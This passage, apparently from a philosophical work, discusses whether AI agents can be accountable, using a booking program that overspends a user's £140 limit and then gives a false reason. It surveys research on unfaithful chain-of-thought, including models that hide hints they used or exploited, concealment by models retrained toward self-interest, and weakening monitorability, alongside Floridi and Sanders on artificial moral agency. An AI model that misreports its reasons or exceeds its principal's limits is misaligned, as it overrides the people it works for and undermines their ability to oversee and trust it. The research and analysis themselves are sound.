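Neither Smith nor Gardner can require accountable agents to know their own reasons perfectly. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people often reach moral judgements by quick intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards. Gardner accepts that everyone tends to rationalise, and takes this as a sign of how badly people want to be responsible. If occasionally making up reasons disqualified an agent, no human would be accountable. This argument does not cover an agent that always made up its reasons afterwards.

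An agent can explain its actions fluently without being responsible for them. Gardner describes a woman who wears a disguise in the street because she believes that security cameras are tracking her. She can tell anyone why she wears it, but her belief is false, she has no reason to hold it, and nothing will change her mind. Gardner concludes that she is not responsible for wearing the disguise, although she may be responsible for everything else she does that day.

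Her case suggests that responsibility need not be all or nothing. Gardner says the same of children, who gradually become responsible for more of what they do. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Loh, 2020) describes the traditional view similarly. On that view, the sun is only metaphorically responsible for melting a candle, because it cannot explain itself. A responsible agent must be able to communicate, act autonomously and exercise judgement, but it can have each of these abilities in degrees. A program might therefore be able to account for its choice of train but not for exceeding the price limit. Coeckelbergh and Loh want to replace this view because they think a list of required abilities leaves us unable to assign responsibility when machines are involved.

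### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps somebody else can give an account for an agent that cannot give one. Defendants often let their lawyers speak for them, and Gardner does not think this makes them any less responsible. But a lawyer has to get the story from the defendant before fitting it into legal categories, and the reasons the lawyer offers are still the defendant's.

A guardian may be in a different position from the lawyer. Suppose a two-year-old drops her father's phone into a neighbour's pond. Her father can apologise, pay for any harm to the fish, and explain that she has been dropping everything into water this week. He can also answer for leaving her alone with the phone. But he can't give the neighbour her justification, because she may not have had one. If she were seven, he could ask her why she did it and pass on her answer, which would make his role more like the lawyer's.

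So a proxy can deliver an agent's account only if the agent is capable of having one. An engineer who explains what a booking program did is in the same position as the toddler's father, unless the program had reasons that the engineer can report. A similar problem arises with a company's spokesman, because it is debatable whether a company has reasons apart from those of its staff.

### Answering to someone with standing

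For Gardner, basic responsibility is the ability to explain oneself to anyone who cares to listen, whether a judge, a friend in the pub or a stranger on a bus. Accountability requires more than this. One cannot owe anyone an ability, he says, though one can owe it to someone to exercise that ability. *Answering for Crime* (Duff, 2007) instead treats responsibility as being answerable to those with the standing to call one to account.

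Gardner accepts that there is such a sense of "responsible", and says that people now often reserve the word "accountable" for it. Duff thinks it is none of his business if a stranger treats her friend badly. Gardner thinks Duff has some reason to care, but usually not enough to give him a right to interfere. Duff also thinks that standing rests on a relationship, such as friendship or citizenship, while Gardner doubts that criminal courts need one. The traveller has standing on either view, because the program spent her money.

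In *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018), Duff also argues that you are answerable to me only if I treat you with respect, take your answer seriously and am ready to answer to you myself. Few people who complain to a booking program think they owe it any of this. If Duff is right, either they are not really holding it to account or they owe it more than they think. However, his requirement suits courts and friendships better than relationships between principals and agents, since a client does not have to justify her standards to her estate agent.

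Stephen Darwall makes the relation between the two parties even more important in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could say you are in pain, which would give anyone a reason to help. Or you could demand that he move, and so appeal to your authority to decide who stands on your feet. Darwall argues that such a demand presupposes that the man can recognise your authority and hold himself to what you ask. If he moves only because you have threatened him, he has given you what you wanted without accepting that he owed it to you. Darwall also thinks people who make these claims on one another must share the standing to make them.

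Darwall's theory therefore requires the most of a machine. A program would have to recognise the traveller's complaint as a legitimate claim on it and criticise its own conduct accordingly. Changing its behaviour after she gave it a bad rating would not show this, any more than the man's moving his foot under threat would. If the program belonged to Darwall's community of accountable agents, it could also make claims on her. This seems too much to require for agent-accountability. An estate agent can make such claims as a person, but his client's right to know what he did with her money comes from the work he agreed to do for her.

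### The £140 ticket again

The traveller's human assistant can give all three kinds of account. He can forward the receipt, tell her that he searched late in the day when few fares were left, and say that he bought the non-refundable ticket because she had to be at the meeting. If she objects that he should have phoned her first, he can defend his decision or admit that she is right.

The program's log is a good enough record to show that it overspent. Suppose an engineer studies the log and finds that the program had treated a "flexible" fare as refundable, although the fare only allowed her to change trains, and that her £100 limit had dropped out of the text the program was working from before it paid. This explanation is useful because the firm can use it to repair the program. But like the story in which B falls onto C, it doesn't include any reason the program had for spending £140.

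Suppose the program writes: "The refundable tickets had sold out, and you could not miss the meeting." Her assistant might have used the same words. On the minimal reading, this would be the program's own justification if those considerations led it to buy the ticket and it could respond sensibly to her objections. On the stricter reading, the program would also have to care whether they were good reasons. She cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the program meets even the minimal test, which is why researchers study AI explanations experimentally. In this case, the engineer has already found that the program bought the ticket because it misread the fare and lost track of her limit, so the reason it gave her is false.

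## Whether AI systems can truthfully explain their own conduct

The traveller would not have learned that the booking program's reply was false if an engineer had not studied the log. Language models, which write such replies, learn from large amounts of human text, including many explanations of why people did things. A model can therefore write a convincing explanation of its own conduct whether or not that explanation is accurate.

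Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually influenced the answer. A faithful explanation need not be a good justification. For example, "I chose C because a professor told me to" is faithful if the professor's opinion made the difference, even if she was wrong. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and much of the research is about whether that record is accurate.

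### Planting a hint

In a common test of whether models explain their answers truthfully, an experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the switch, although models sometimes answer the same question differently for no obvious reason. The experimenter then reads the chain of thought. If it discusses only the subject of the question and not the hint, it has probably left out what changed the answer.

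In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether models disclose their use of six types of hint. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

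Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in about 70% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Larger models did not consistently mention the hint more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous or the model had changed. A different grading method raised the average to 83% on the same 10,276 answers. So no single figure describes how faithful models are, but every model in both studies left out some of the hints it had used.

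The models most often mentioned hints that involved breaking rules. They mentioned 79% of hints from a stolen answer key, 54% of those from a professor, and 36% of those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before. A booking program is much more likely to defer to a customer, or to its own earlier answer, than to come across stolen information.

The traveller would usually see only the program's final reply, which may leave out more than the chain of thought does. By a rough count of keywords, Young found that about 88% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompts told the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so leaving out the hint was not necessarily concealment.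 Asking the model afterwards why it chose C would be a fairer test.

A booking program also gets much of its information from emails, calendars and websites rather than from the request. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of information affects what models disclose. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has access to information about the political views of the person it is helping. The researchers put this information either in the person's message or in a tool's output, as a plain summary or as raw material such as old emails. When an answer followed the person's views, they checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned those views.

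All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than through a message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the person's views from raw material. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the difference between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of these it did so mostly by making them less open about messages. These results suggest that if a program read in the traveller's emails that she hates early starts and bought her a later, more expensive ticket, its reasoning might well not mention the emails.

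### Changing the reasons a model gives

Developers can change the reasons a model gives by training it further or by changing its standing instructions. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models, one on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating drawn from online communities, and the other on the same rules rewritten to favour self-interest. In one of the dilemmas they then gave the models, an assistant in a personnel department learns that an unqualified candidate was chosen through favouritism, and must either process the decision silently or leak it to the victim.

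Two of the researchers classified a sample of the models' rationales without knowing which version had written them. The original LLaMA model cited safety rules or policies in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the self-interested rules, it cited strategic aims, such as protecting a reputation, in 85%. The Pixtral model shifted in the same direction, and Qwen shifted less. Instructions could produce equally large changes. When told to value honesty and fairness, every version of LLaMA cited moral principles every time, and the opposite instruction led even the original model to cite self-interest in 85% of cases. Each percentage for LLaMA comes from only 20 rationales, so the figures are rough.

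The rationales may still have been true. In the researchers' examples, the retrained LLaMA also acted differently, concealing what the original model revealed. A person whose values had changed would likewise act differently and give different reasons for their actions.

Nguyen and colleagues treat a rationale as an account even if the model produced it after choosing, because a forum judges the explanation it receives rather than hidden processes. But a forum also wants to know whether the explanation is true, which is why Bovens's medical tribunal asks the surgeon about the page missing from her notes. Nguyen and colleagues do identify a real danger in the models trained on self-interested rules, which produced clear statements of their principles and acted on them consistently, making a bad account harder to challenge than a muddled one.

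### Explanations as predictions

Hint tests are designed to find failures, so they may make explanations seem less useful than they are. A faithful explanation should help us predict what a model will do in similar cases. If the booking program really bought a non-refundable ticket because the refundable ones had sold out, it should buy a refundable one when one is available.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models. They asked each model, for example, whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and why. Other models then predicted what it would answer about a slightly different patient, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

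(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 9 of every 30 errors, for a score of 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about how they would behave.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor that had read the explanation made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men.

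Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would have helped the predictors as much. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. For the Qwen models, for instance, the score was 34% with their own explanations and 31% with another model's. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that an outsider's lack, but most of their benefit came from information the outsider could also provide. The main tests covered only choices between two answers, which are much simpler than searching for a ticket, comparing fares and paying.

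### Reporting internal states

A model's explanations would be easier to trust if we knew it could detect what was happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments on this that Anthropic published in 2025. As a model processes text, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by text in capital letters and subtracted those produced by a control text, which left a pattern representing capitals. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

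Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials under the best conditions, but it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model could not have inferred the injection from its own reply, because it reported the injection before mentioning the concept. However, Lindsey warns that it may have invented other details, such as how the thought felt.

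Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A booking program might write "I checked your limit before paying" because programs like it usually do. Even if the statement were true, it would not be based on what the program had just done.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training can produce reports that rely on signals merely correlated with the internal state they describe. When they altered models' internal values and trained the models to report the altered values, the reports became more accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes measuring whether a model's description of its behaviour shares a causal mechanism with the behaviour itself.

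In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its reports of internal changes. They injected a pattern at one of ten positions in a text and asked three small models to name the position or answer "none". On average the models named the right position in 44–66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing. But LLaMA also wrongly reported a change in, on average, more than a third of the trials without one. One group of components affected whether a model reported a change, and another helped determine which position it named. Some critics think these experiments show only that models can detect that something is abnormal. Zou and colleagues reply that this still counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change.

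*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports other evidence that is mixed. A model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. And a model's ability to notice an injected pattern is far from enough to show that it can correctly identify why it spent £140.

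### How people compare

People also misreport their reasons. In experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. In one experiment, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. This experiment is very close to a hint test. Young tried something similar by always listing the wrong answer first, but this changed only 186 of almost 6,000 answers.

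In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

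In a similar experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it did not belong, and then asked Claude whether it had meant to write it. Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a pattern for "bread" into Claude's earlier activations, Claude said it had intended the word. Like the people with the photographs, Claude took responsibility for something it had not done, although the experimenter had to alter its internal state as well as the result.

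People and models seem to differ in degree rather than in kind in how accurately they explain their own conduct. The difference would be one of kind if models' explanations were unrelated to what produced their answers, but in the experiments the explanations often mention the planted hint and help others predict what the model will do. The size of the difference is hard to estimate because the experimenters chose situations likely to produce inaccurate explanations, and both people and models may do better in ordinary life. A further question is whether a model has any intentions for its explanations to describe.

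Others can change a model's account of its conduct more easily than a person's. An employer can coach her staff in what to tell customers, but some will forget or refuse. A developer can change the reasons that thousands of copies of a model give by adding a sentence to its instructions.

### Checking from outside

Investigators can also check a model's reasons by running it again with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a person. Suppose the engineer deletes the meeting from the traveller's calendar and repeats her request several times. If the program still pays £140, the meeting was probably not its reason. If it now waits for a cheaper fare, the meeting probably made a difference, and the engineer can tell the traveller so. Outsiders can therefore sometimes supply the program's justification, as well as a record and an explanation.

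This is not always possible. The engineer has to know which fares the program saw, and those fares may no longer be on sale. The firm may have since replaced the model, or may rent it from a developer that doesn't let customers examine its activations. Even with full access, Zou and colleagues traced only one narrow type of report, in small models. Reading the chain of thought is easier. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

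### Designing software to give accounts

Whether an AI system can truthfully explain its conduct depends largely on what it recorded at the time. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need to give accounts and demand them from people or other programs. They argue that an agent should prepare for questions before it acts, for example by choosing a plan that includes keeping good records. As it works, it should save a trace, which records the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, why it chose one, and what happened. They admit that nobody can be sure in advance which details will matter, and that a trace may expose the affairs of other people the agent is working for.

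The agent must then decide how much of the trace to pass on, since few people could make sense of all of it. Waldron's principal is entitled to an account she can understand, so the agent would need to select what bears on her question and add more when she asks. Cranefield and Oren regard this as an unsolved research problem.

Software that asks others to account for their conduct faces different problems, such as judging when a bad result is worth investigating. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes, the passenger can't reasonably complain when it takes 25. Even if the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, a complaint may not be worth the trouble unless the passenger has missed an expensive flight. The software also has to distinguish bad luck from poor work. A city might build its storm drains to handle the worst rain in 20 years but not the worst in 100, and after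 an extreme flood it could defend that choice by showing that other cities do the same.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the whole process with an imaginary earthquake. A robot delivers supplies hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it did not take a more direct route, and it replies that another robot was in the way, rescuing casualties. It then met an obstacle that was not on its map. Asked why it had not requested a new map, it cites a rule that allowed this only if the existing map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the rule rather than punishing the robot, and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. When several drones later stop working, a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

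The robot's account is useful because the rule it cites did govern its action. Programmers can build this into software that looks up explicit rules before acting. A language model can just as easily cite a rule it did not follow, so a trace of reasons it wrote itself would have the same weakness as a chain of thought. Young describes a partial remedy by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into program code and the code works out the answer. If the booking program worked like this, the traveller could trust its account of comparing the fare with her limit, because the comparison would be a line of code that either ran or did not. She still could not learn from the code why the model had treated a "flexible" fare as refundable.

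## Floridi and Sanders: accountable without being responsible

The traveller's program could be accountable for the £140 ticket, in Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's sense of the word, even if it could never explain the purchase. Floridi, a philosopher, and Sanders, a computer scientist, both worked at Oxford when they published *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality". By "agent" they mean a thing that acts, whether or not it has a principal.

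Floridi later restated the argument on his own in a chapter, *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature*, based on the 2004 paper. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) made the argument part of a much broader theory, in which everything that exists has at least a little moral value. One can accept his claims about agents without accepting that theory.

### Starting from the harm

Philosophers have traditionally divided evil into moral evil, which human beings cause, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as floods and disease. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi and Sanders proposed a third category, artificial evil, for the harm that autonomous software does. They define an evil action as one that does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to the welfare of whoever or whatever it affects. They think "evil" applies primarily to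 actions, and to agents only because of what they do or are disposed to do.

On this definition, we can recognise an evil action by looking at its victim. If a program wipes a hospital's records, we can see the damage without knowing whether the program wanted to cause it or can want anything. This is why Floridi and Sanders can later leave the agent's mind out of their definition of a moral agent.

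Floridi also thinks moral philosophers have been readier to widen the class of patients than the class of agents. He attributes to Kant and many Christian thinkers what he calls the standard position, that the two classes contain the same beings. Environmental ethicists have argued since the 1960s that animals and other parts of nature are patients too, but they have said little about new kinds of agent. People treat companies as agents, but they usually assume that the humans inside them are the only real sources of what the companies do. Floridi rejects that assumption for both companies and software.

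### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think that whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features we observe. Floridi's chapter introduces the idea with three people discussing something they never name. Anne, who thinks like an owner, says it has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage and has had only one previous owner. Ben, who thinks like a mechanic, notices that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, who thinks like an insurer, mentions its stable market value and expensive spare parts. They are probably discussing a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. Each describes it correctly, but at a different level of abstraction.

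A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable limited to a specified kind of data, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For the traveller's ticket, "price paid, in pounds" and "refundable, yes or no" could both be observables. If a buyer called Delia joins the conversation and observes everything that Anne and Ben each observe, her level is lower, or more concrete, than either of theirs. Similarly, the engineer who reads the booking program's log works at a lower level than the traveller, who sees only her request, the ticket and the program's reply.

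Floridi thinks people often argue fruitlessly over what a thing is because they haven't settled the level at which they are describing it. He credits Alan Turing with avoiding this mistake in 1950. Turing specified that a judge could observe only a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do under those conditions to count as intelligent, without defining intelligence itself.

Floridi argues that this is not relativism, under which anything could be an agent if described in the right way. People choose a level for a purpose, and some levels suit a given purpose better than others. A child playing a game can reasonably treat his father's shoes as ships, but that level would not serve him if he grew up to be Columbus and had to sail to America. So anyone who calls a program an agent must be able to justify the purpose for which they chose that level. Floridi adds that most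 things are not agents at any level, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi starts by describing a human being, Alice, at a very abstract level, where an agent is any system that produces an effect on its environment. At this level Alice is no different from an earthquake. Few people would call an earthquake an agent, so he adds observables until they distinguish the two.

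To do this, he describes a system as moving between states. Its state is the set of values that its observables have at a given moment, and its transition rules determine which states can follow. An agent must then meet three criteria at the chosen level:

- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment can act upon each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its state without direct response to interaction.
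- **Adaptability:** the agent's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

Even a swinging pendulum is autonomous in this sense. Autonomy here doesn't require making choices, or giving oneself a moral law, which is Kant's idea of it. The table below lists Floridi's examples as they would appear to someone watching through a video camera for 30 seconds.

| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
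|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge processional vehicle) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Alice is an agent at this level. The results would change if the observer could see more. An observer who watched for centuries, for example, would see the rock erode, which would make it interactive. Some of the entries are debatable even at the level Floridi specifies. He defines adaptability in terms of an agent's interactions, yet he lists the solar system as adaptable but not interactive. He later says that a hospital thermostat, considered at a different level, is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

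Whether SmartPaint, a coating that warns of damage to a structure, counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction. When the structure vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures, the paint's electrical properties change. An observer who measures only those properties sees them change for no apparent reason, so the paint seems autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If she also has data on the vibrations, Floridi says, the paint meets all three criteria and is an agent. If she then learns how the paint works, she can see that the vibrations directly determine its electrical properties, and it no longer counts as an agent.

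### The matchbox machine

Floridi's most detailed example is Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the machine can face on its turn. Each box holds beads whose colours stand for the legal moves. Menace plays first. Its operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes the corresponding move. After the opponent replies, the operator does the same with the box for the new position.

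When the game ends, the operator adjusts every box that Menace used. If Menace lost, he removes the bead he took from each box. If it drew, he puts the bead back with another of the same colour, and if it won, he puts it back with three more. Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three possible opening moves, which are the centre, a corner and a side. The chance of opening in a corner is 4 in 12, or 33%. It rises to 7 in 15, or 47%, after a win that began in a corner, and falls to 3 in 11, or 27%, after a loss that began there. Once Menace has played enough games, it never loses.

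Floridi considers Menace at three levels:

- **A single game.** The observer sees the board after each move but not the boxes. Menace responds to its opponent, so it is interactive, and Floridi also counts it as autonomous. But one game can't reveal whether its way of choosing moves ever changes, so it is not adaptable and not an agent.
- **A tournament.** The observer sees many games and notices that Menace loses less and less often. The rule by which it chooses moves seems to be changing with experience. Menace is now adaptable as well, so it is an agent.
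- **The whole system.** The observer also sees the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions. She realises that the rule has been the same all along: draw a bead at random from the right box, then adjust the boxes after the game. Only the number of beads has changed, and that is part of Menace's state. So it is not adaptable, and it stops being an agent.

The same reasoning applies to software that learns. Floridi points out that users of early software could read its code, whereas the code of nearly all commercial programs is now hidden. He therefore thinks it is appropriate to analyze such programs at a level of abstraction that leaves out the code, and that many of them are agents at this level.

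It seems odd that a program should count as an agent for a customer who cannot read its code but not for an engineer who can. If ignorance of the code were the only reason for choosing the higher level, a company could turn its software into an agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi gives a better reason for not always preferring the most detailed level, which is that the right level for discussing moral agents must be one at which human beings qualify. If scientists could observe every change in Alice's brain, her learning might also look like a change of state under fixed physical laws, and she would be disqualified too if this disqualified Menace.

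The booking program could pass or fail the test in much the same way as Menace. A traveller who watched it buy one ticket would have no evidence that it was adaptable. If the firm regularly retrained it on complaints, someone who followed its purchases for a year might see it learn to stay within customers' limits. An engineer who knew the training procedure might reply that the procedure had stayed the same while the numbers inside the model changed.

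### From agent to moral agent

Floridi next asks what makes an agent a moral agent. He gives two definitions:

- An action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil.
- A moral agent is any agent that can perform morally qualifiable actions.

Neither definition settles whether to judge a particular action by its results or by the agent's intentions or principles. In the 2013 book, Floridi adds that good actions decrease "metaphysical entropy" and evil actions increase it. He uses the term for the opposite of being, which covers the damage and destruction of things of every kind.

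Floridi and Sanders apply the definitions to two entities in a hospital, H and W, which we watch through a security camera. Both record facts about a patient's health, so they are interactive. Both make decisions that change the room's temperature, using old and new information rather than just reacting to events, so they are autonomous. Both change their procedures after treatments succeed or fail, so they are adaptable. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. Either act is morally qualifiable, so H and W are both moral agents.

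One of the two agents, H and W, is human and the other artificial, and Floridi doesn't reveal which. If we cannot tell them apart, he argues, we must count artificial agents among the moral agents. He compares this to Turing's test, which has a similar weakness. The example shows that we cannot tell H from W by what the camera records, but not that the camera records everything that matters. We might be equally unable to tell a nurse who gives a fatal dose by mistake from one who commits murder. Floridi would say that the two nurses differ in their responsibility and that both are moral agents.

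Floridi recognises that an opponent could reverse his argument. The opponent might say that artificial agents are obviously not moral agents, so if H and W both qualify, the level of abstraction must have left something out. He considers four suggestions about what is missing.

### No goals, no intentions, no freedom

Software can already pursue goals and revise them, so Floridi finds it easy to answer the objection that artificial agents have none. We could add goal-directed behaviour as a requirement at this level of abstraction, and H and W would both still qualify. He prefers to leave it out because he also wants to describe the good and harm that groups and institutions do, which he thinks would otherwise be hard to understand.

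A program that pursues a goal may not intend or want to do what it does, or know that it is doing it. Floridi replies that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states, so we should decide whether something is a moral agent from what we can observe. An agent that takes part in the "moral game" is a moral agent, whether or not it knows that it is playing. Its intentions become relevant when we ask whether it is also responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could regard human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies with no mental life.

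Intentions are hard to observe, but that is not a very strong reason to ignore them. Jurors cannot look into a defendant's mind either, yet they must decide whether he meant to kill. Floridi's reply therefore depends mainly on his claim that intentions matter for responsibility and not for moral agency. Critics who think moral agency requires a mind do not accept this claim.

His answer to the objection about freedom is similar. Artificial agents are free, he says, in the sense that they are non-deterministic, meaning the same state can lead to more than one next state. They could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently because they are informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptable. He thinks this is enough, and that it lets us avoid the debate about free will and determinism.

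But Floridi also says that a system typically looks non-deterministic because we are not observing what would let us predict its next state. If so, an agent might be free at one level and not at another. Randomness also does little to make an agent free in the ordinary sense. Drawing beads at random makes Menace's moves unpredictable but gives it no control over them. The reply works better if Floridi's argument requires only that an agent can behave differently in different circumstances, as both programs and people can.

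### No responsibility

Floridi takes the last objection most seriously. According to this objection, it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, so perhaps software cannot be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be something we could in principle put on trial.

Floridi first distinguishes two reasons for not holding an agent responsible. Holding it responsible may be unfair, for instance because the agent lacked information or had no alternative. Or it may make no sense, because the agent is not the kind of thing that can be responsible. Floridi agrees with the objection that holding software responsible makes no sense, but he denies that this rules out software being a moral agent.

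Floridi thinks the objection takes a shortcut rather than resting on a confusion. According to the objection, identifying the source of a moral action is pointless unless we can also judge whether that source deserves praise or blame. This would be right if assigning responsibility were the only reason for making moral judgements about what agents do. Floridi calls that assumption a "juridical fallacy" and gives three counterexamples.

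Good parents tell small children that they have done something right or wrong long before the children are responsible for their actions. But the children will become responsible, and part of their parents' aim is to bring this about, so Floridi looks for an example without this complication.

A search-and-rescue dog finds a missing person and saves her life. Her relief and gratitude do not make the dog responsible, since the dog treats the search as a game. Floridi nevertheless concludes that the dog is a moral agent, because it is the source of a morally good action. The dog is his most useful example for software because it will never become responsible and does not understand the good it does. An opponent could accept these facts and still prefer to say that the dog did something useful and its trainers did something morally good.

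The third example is Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, but did both. Floridi says Oedipus is not responsible for the outcome of his well-meant efforts but is still accountable for it, because he remains its only source. Floridi thinks this is part of what makes the story tragic. The example shows that a person can be the source of an evil without deserving blame for it. But Oedipus has intentions, understands what he has done and can explain how it happened, so we can't conclude from his case that something without a mind could be accountable.

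### Accountable and responsible

Floridi's definitions of the two terms are as follows:

- An agent is morally accountable for x if it is the source of x and x is morally qualifiable.
- To be morally responsible for x as well, the agent must have the right intentional states.

Accountability is therefore necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since Oedipus and the dog are accountable without being responsible. The same is true of HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked who is to blame when HAL kills. Floridi answers that HAL is accountable if it meets the three criteria, but that we could blame it only if it also had a mental life.

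This kind of accountability, source-accountability, involves an agent and something it did, but doesn't require anyone the agent must answer to. A castaway who destroys the last nest of a rare bird is accountable for it in this sense, even if nobody ever finds out. So Floridi's argument supports the claim that the £140 purchase came from the booking program, but not that the program owes the traveller an explanation. Some critics doubt that merely being the source of something should be called accountability.

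### Judging an agent by a threshold

Calling an agent accountable does not settle whether it is good or bad. To judge that, Floridi and Sanders propose a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value. People agree beforehand on a limit for this value, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good at that level if the function's value never exceeds the tolerance.

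Take a spam filter that learns which emails its user wants. It makes a mistake whenever it blocks a message that it should let through, or lets through one that it should block. Floridi suggests using the percentage of mistakes as the threshold function:

value = (messages filtered wrongly ÷ all incoming messages) × 100

Suppose the user sets the tolerance at 2%. The filter counts as good if it makes 15 mistakes in 1,000 messages (1.5%) but fails if it makes 25 (2.5%). In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders counted the filter's action as bad if it got even one message wrong. Floridi finds a percentage more realistic for judging the filter itself, since it is still learning.

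The definition requires the value to stay within the tolerance at all times, but a filter that gets one of its first ten messages wrong has an error rate of 10% at that point, however well it does later. So the user would have to wait for a minimum number of messages before judging the filter, or allow it some time to learn. Floridi allows time for learning when he imagines Menace as the opponent in a computer game. The function is then the number of games Menace needs before it stops losing for good, and Menace behaves unethically if this number exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he argues, people would win too easily, which might ruin the game commercially and would give them a false idea of their skill.

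A simple percentage also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose 5 of the filter's 15 mistakes were genuine messages it had blocked and 10 were advertisements it had let through. If the user thinks losing a genuine message is ten times as bad as receiving an advertisement, she could count the mistakes as 5 × 10 + 10 = 60. The value would then be 6%, and the filter would fail. The user has to choose these weights herself. Floridi accepts that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance, but they also need it to define the function.

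He doubts that we could judge people entirely in this way, because we may not be able to express everything relevant about them in numbers. The standards for people rest mostly on consensus, and so far the same is true of organisations, which the public expects to be honest and to treat their employees well.

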